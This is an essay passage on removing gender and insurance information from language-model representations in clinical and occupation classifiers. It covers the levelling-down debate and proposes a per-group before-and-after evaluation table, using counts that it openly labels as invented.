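In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT model on intensive-care notes, with and without an adversary that predicted the patient's gender. They then froze the model and used its vectors for 57 tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or detecting pneumonia. For each task, they tested whether recall (the TPR) differed significantly between men and women.

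Recall differed significantly between women and men in 13 tasks without the adversary and in nine with it. Women had the lower recall in eight of the 13 and in five of the nine. The number of tasks with a significant difference in correctly ruling out a condition stayed at 20. The adversary left most of the gender information in place, as shown by a new classifier whose AUROC for predicting gender fell only from 0.92 to 0.87. Zhang and colleagues judged the improvement insufficient for use in hospitals.

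In their results for health insurance, without correction for multiple tests, debiasing reduced the number of tasks with a significant recall gap for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, from 20 to 16. But these patients had the lower recall in 16 tasks both before and after debiasing, so the whole drop came from tasks where their recall had been higher. With the correction, the number of tasks where their recall was lower fell from 16 to 12, so the conclusion depends on whether the correction is applied. Even with the direction of each gap, a count can't show whether doctors would miss fewer cases among women or patients on Medicaid, because it leaves out each group's recall.

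The legal, hate-speech and clinical studies date from 2020 and 2022. They used encoders that are small by current standards and did not test any of the later nonlinear methods that hide an attribute more completely with less loss of accuracy. Those methods might serve each group better, but low leakage and small gaps between groups are not enough to show it.

### The dispute over levelling down

Several of these results are what Mittelstadt and colleagues call levelling down. They do not rule out that levelling down can be justified, but they argue that researchers in fair machine learning rarely do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it, so groups lose accuracy without anyone having argued that they should.

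Philosophers debated this long before machine learning researchers did. According to the levelling-down objection, if equality were valuable in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help nobody. Critics of egalitarianism consider this absurd. The objection seems to assume that an outcome can only be better if it is better for someone. Temkin (2003) rejects that assumption in *Egalitarianism Defended*. In his view, inequality can be bad even when removing it benefits no one, and an egalitarian can believe this and still oppose blinding people, because equality is not the only thing that matters.

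Another reply concerns what unequal treatment expresses. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* defends restrictions that apply to everyone during an epidemic against the charge that they level down. It argues that such policies reflect a commitment to people's equal moral worth, which can outweigh some gains in well-being. A public employer could make a similar argument. If its software recognises male surgeons far more reliably than female ones, the women have a complaint about how the employer treats them, whether or not a fairer system would find more of them.

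Whether levelling down helps anyone in practice depends partly on what the classifier is used to distribute. In the Bias in Bios test data, 146 of every 1,000 surgeons are women. With the original classifier in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a recruiter searching among 1,000 surgeons would find about 53 of the women and 533 of the men. With the equal-opportunity method, the recruiter would find 54 women and 343 men. If everyone on the list receives an advertisement, one more woman sees it and 190 fewer men do. But if the recruiter draws 20 names from the list for interviews, the women's share of those places rises from 9% to almost 14%, because they compete with fewer men for a fixed number of places.

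In cancer screening, missing a tumour in one patient does not help another. The only argument for levelling down there is that equality is valuable in itself, and few people would accept more missed tumours for that. Using INLP on biographies is also hard to defend on egalitarian grounds, because accuracy fell for both women and men and most of the inequality remained.

### The table an evaluator should demand

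To judge whether removal helped, an evaluator needs each group's results for each class before and after removal, on the same test texts. The table shows the format using invented counts, but the rates are close to those that INLP produced for surgeons and nurses.

| Class and group | Test texts | Correct before | Correct after | Newly right | Newly wrong | Change in TPR, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
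| Surgeons, women | 400 | 145 (36.3%) | 171 (42.8%) | 46 | 20 | +6.5 (+2.6 to +10.4) |
| Surgeons, men | 2,400 | 1,497 (62.4%) | 1,398 (58.3%) | 60 | 159 | −4.1 (−5.3 to −2.9) |
| Nurses, women | 4,200 | 3,383 (80.5%) | 3,173 (75.5%) | 110 | 320 | −5.0 (−6.0 to −4.0) |
| Nurses, men | 450 | 317 (70.4%) | 305 (67.8%) | 30 | 42 | −2.7 (−6.4 to +1.0) |

The gap narrowed by about 11 points for surgeons and about two for nurses, but gaps alone don't show whether the disadvantaged groups became better served. In the table, female surgeons gained and female nurses lost. For male nurses, the worse-served group in their profession, the data are compatible with a small gain or a loss of six points.

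The intervals use the fact that both classifiers saw the same texts. If g texts became right, l became wrong and n is the size of the group, the change is (g − l)/n and the interval extends on either side of it by

1.96 · √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n.

For very small groups, such as the 62 male paralegals, this approximation is poor and an exact test is safer. The table should still include these groups, with their wide intervals, because omitting them would hide people with rare combinations of gender and occupation.

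These intervals reflect only chance variation in the test sample. Results also vary between training runs, so an evaluator should ask for several runs and for the spread of each group's TPR across them. The spread of the gap cannot replace these figures, as the example of the female surgeons showed. The table should also have a total row for each group, calculated with the mix of classes expected in use. Where false positives cause the harm, as in hate-speech detection, the evaluator needs a second table of the same form for texts that do not belong to the class.
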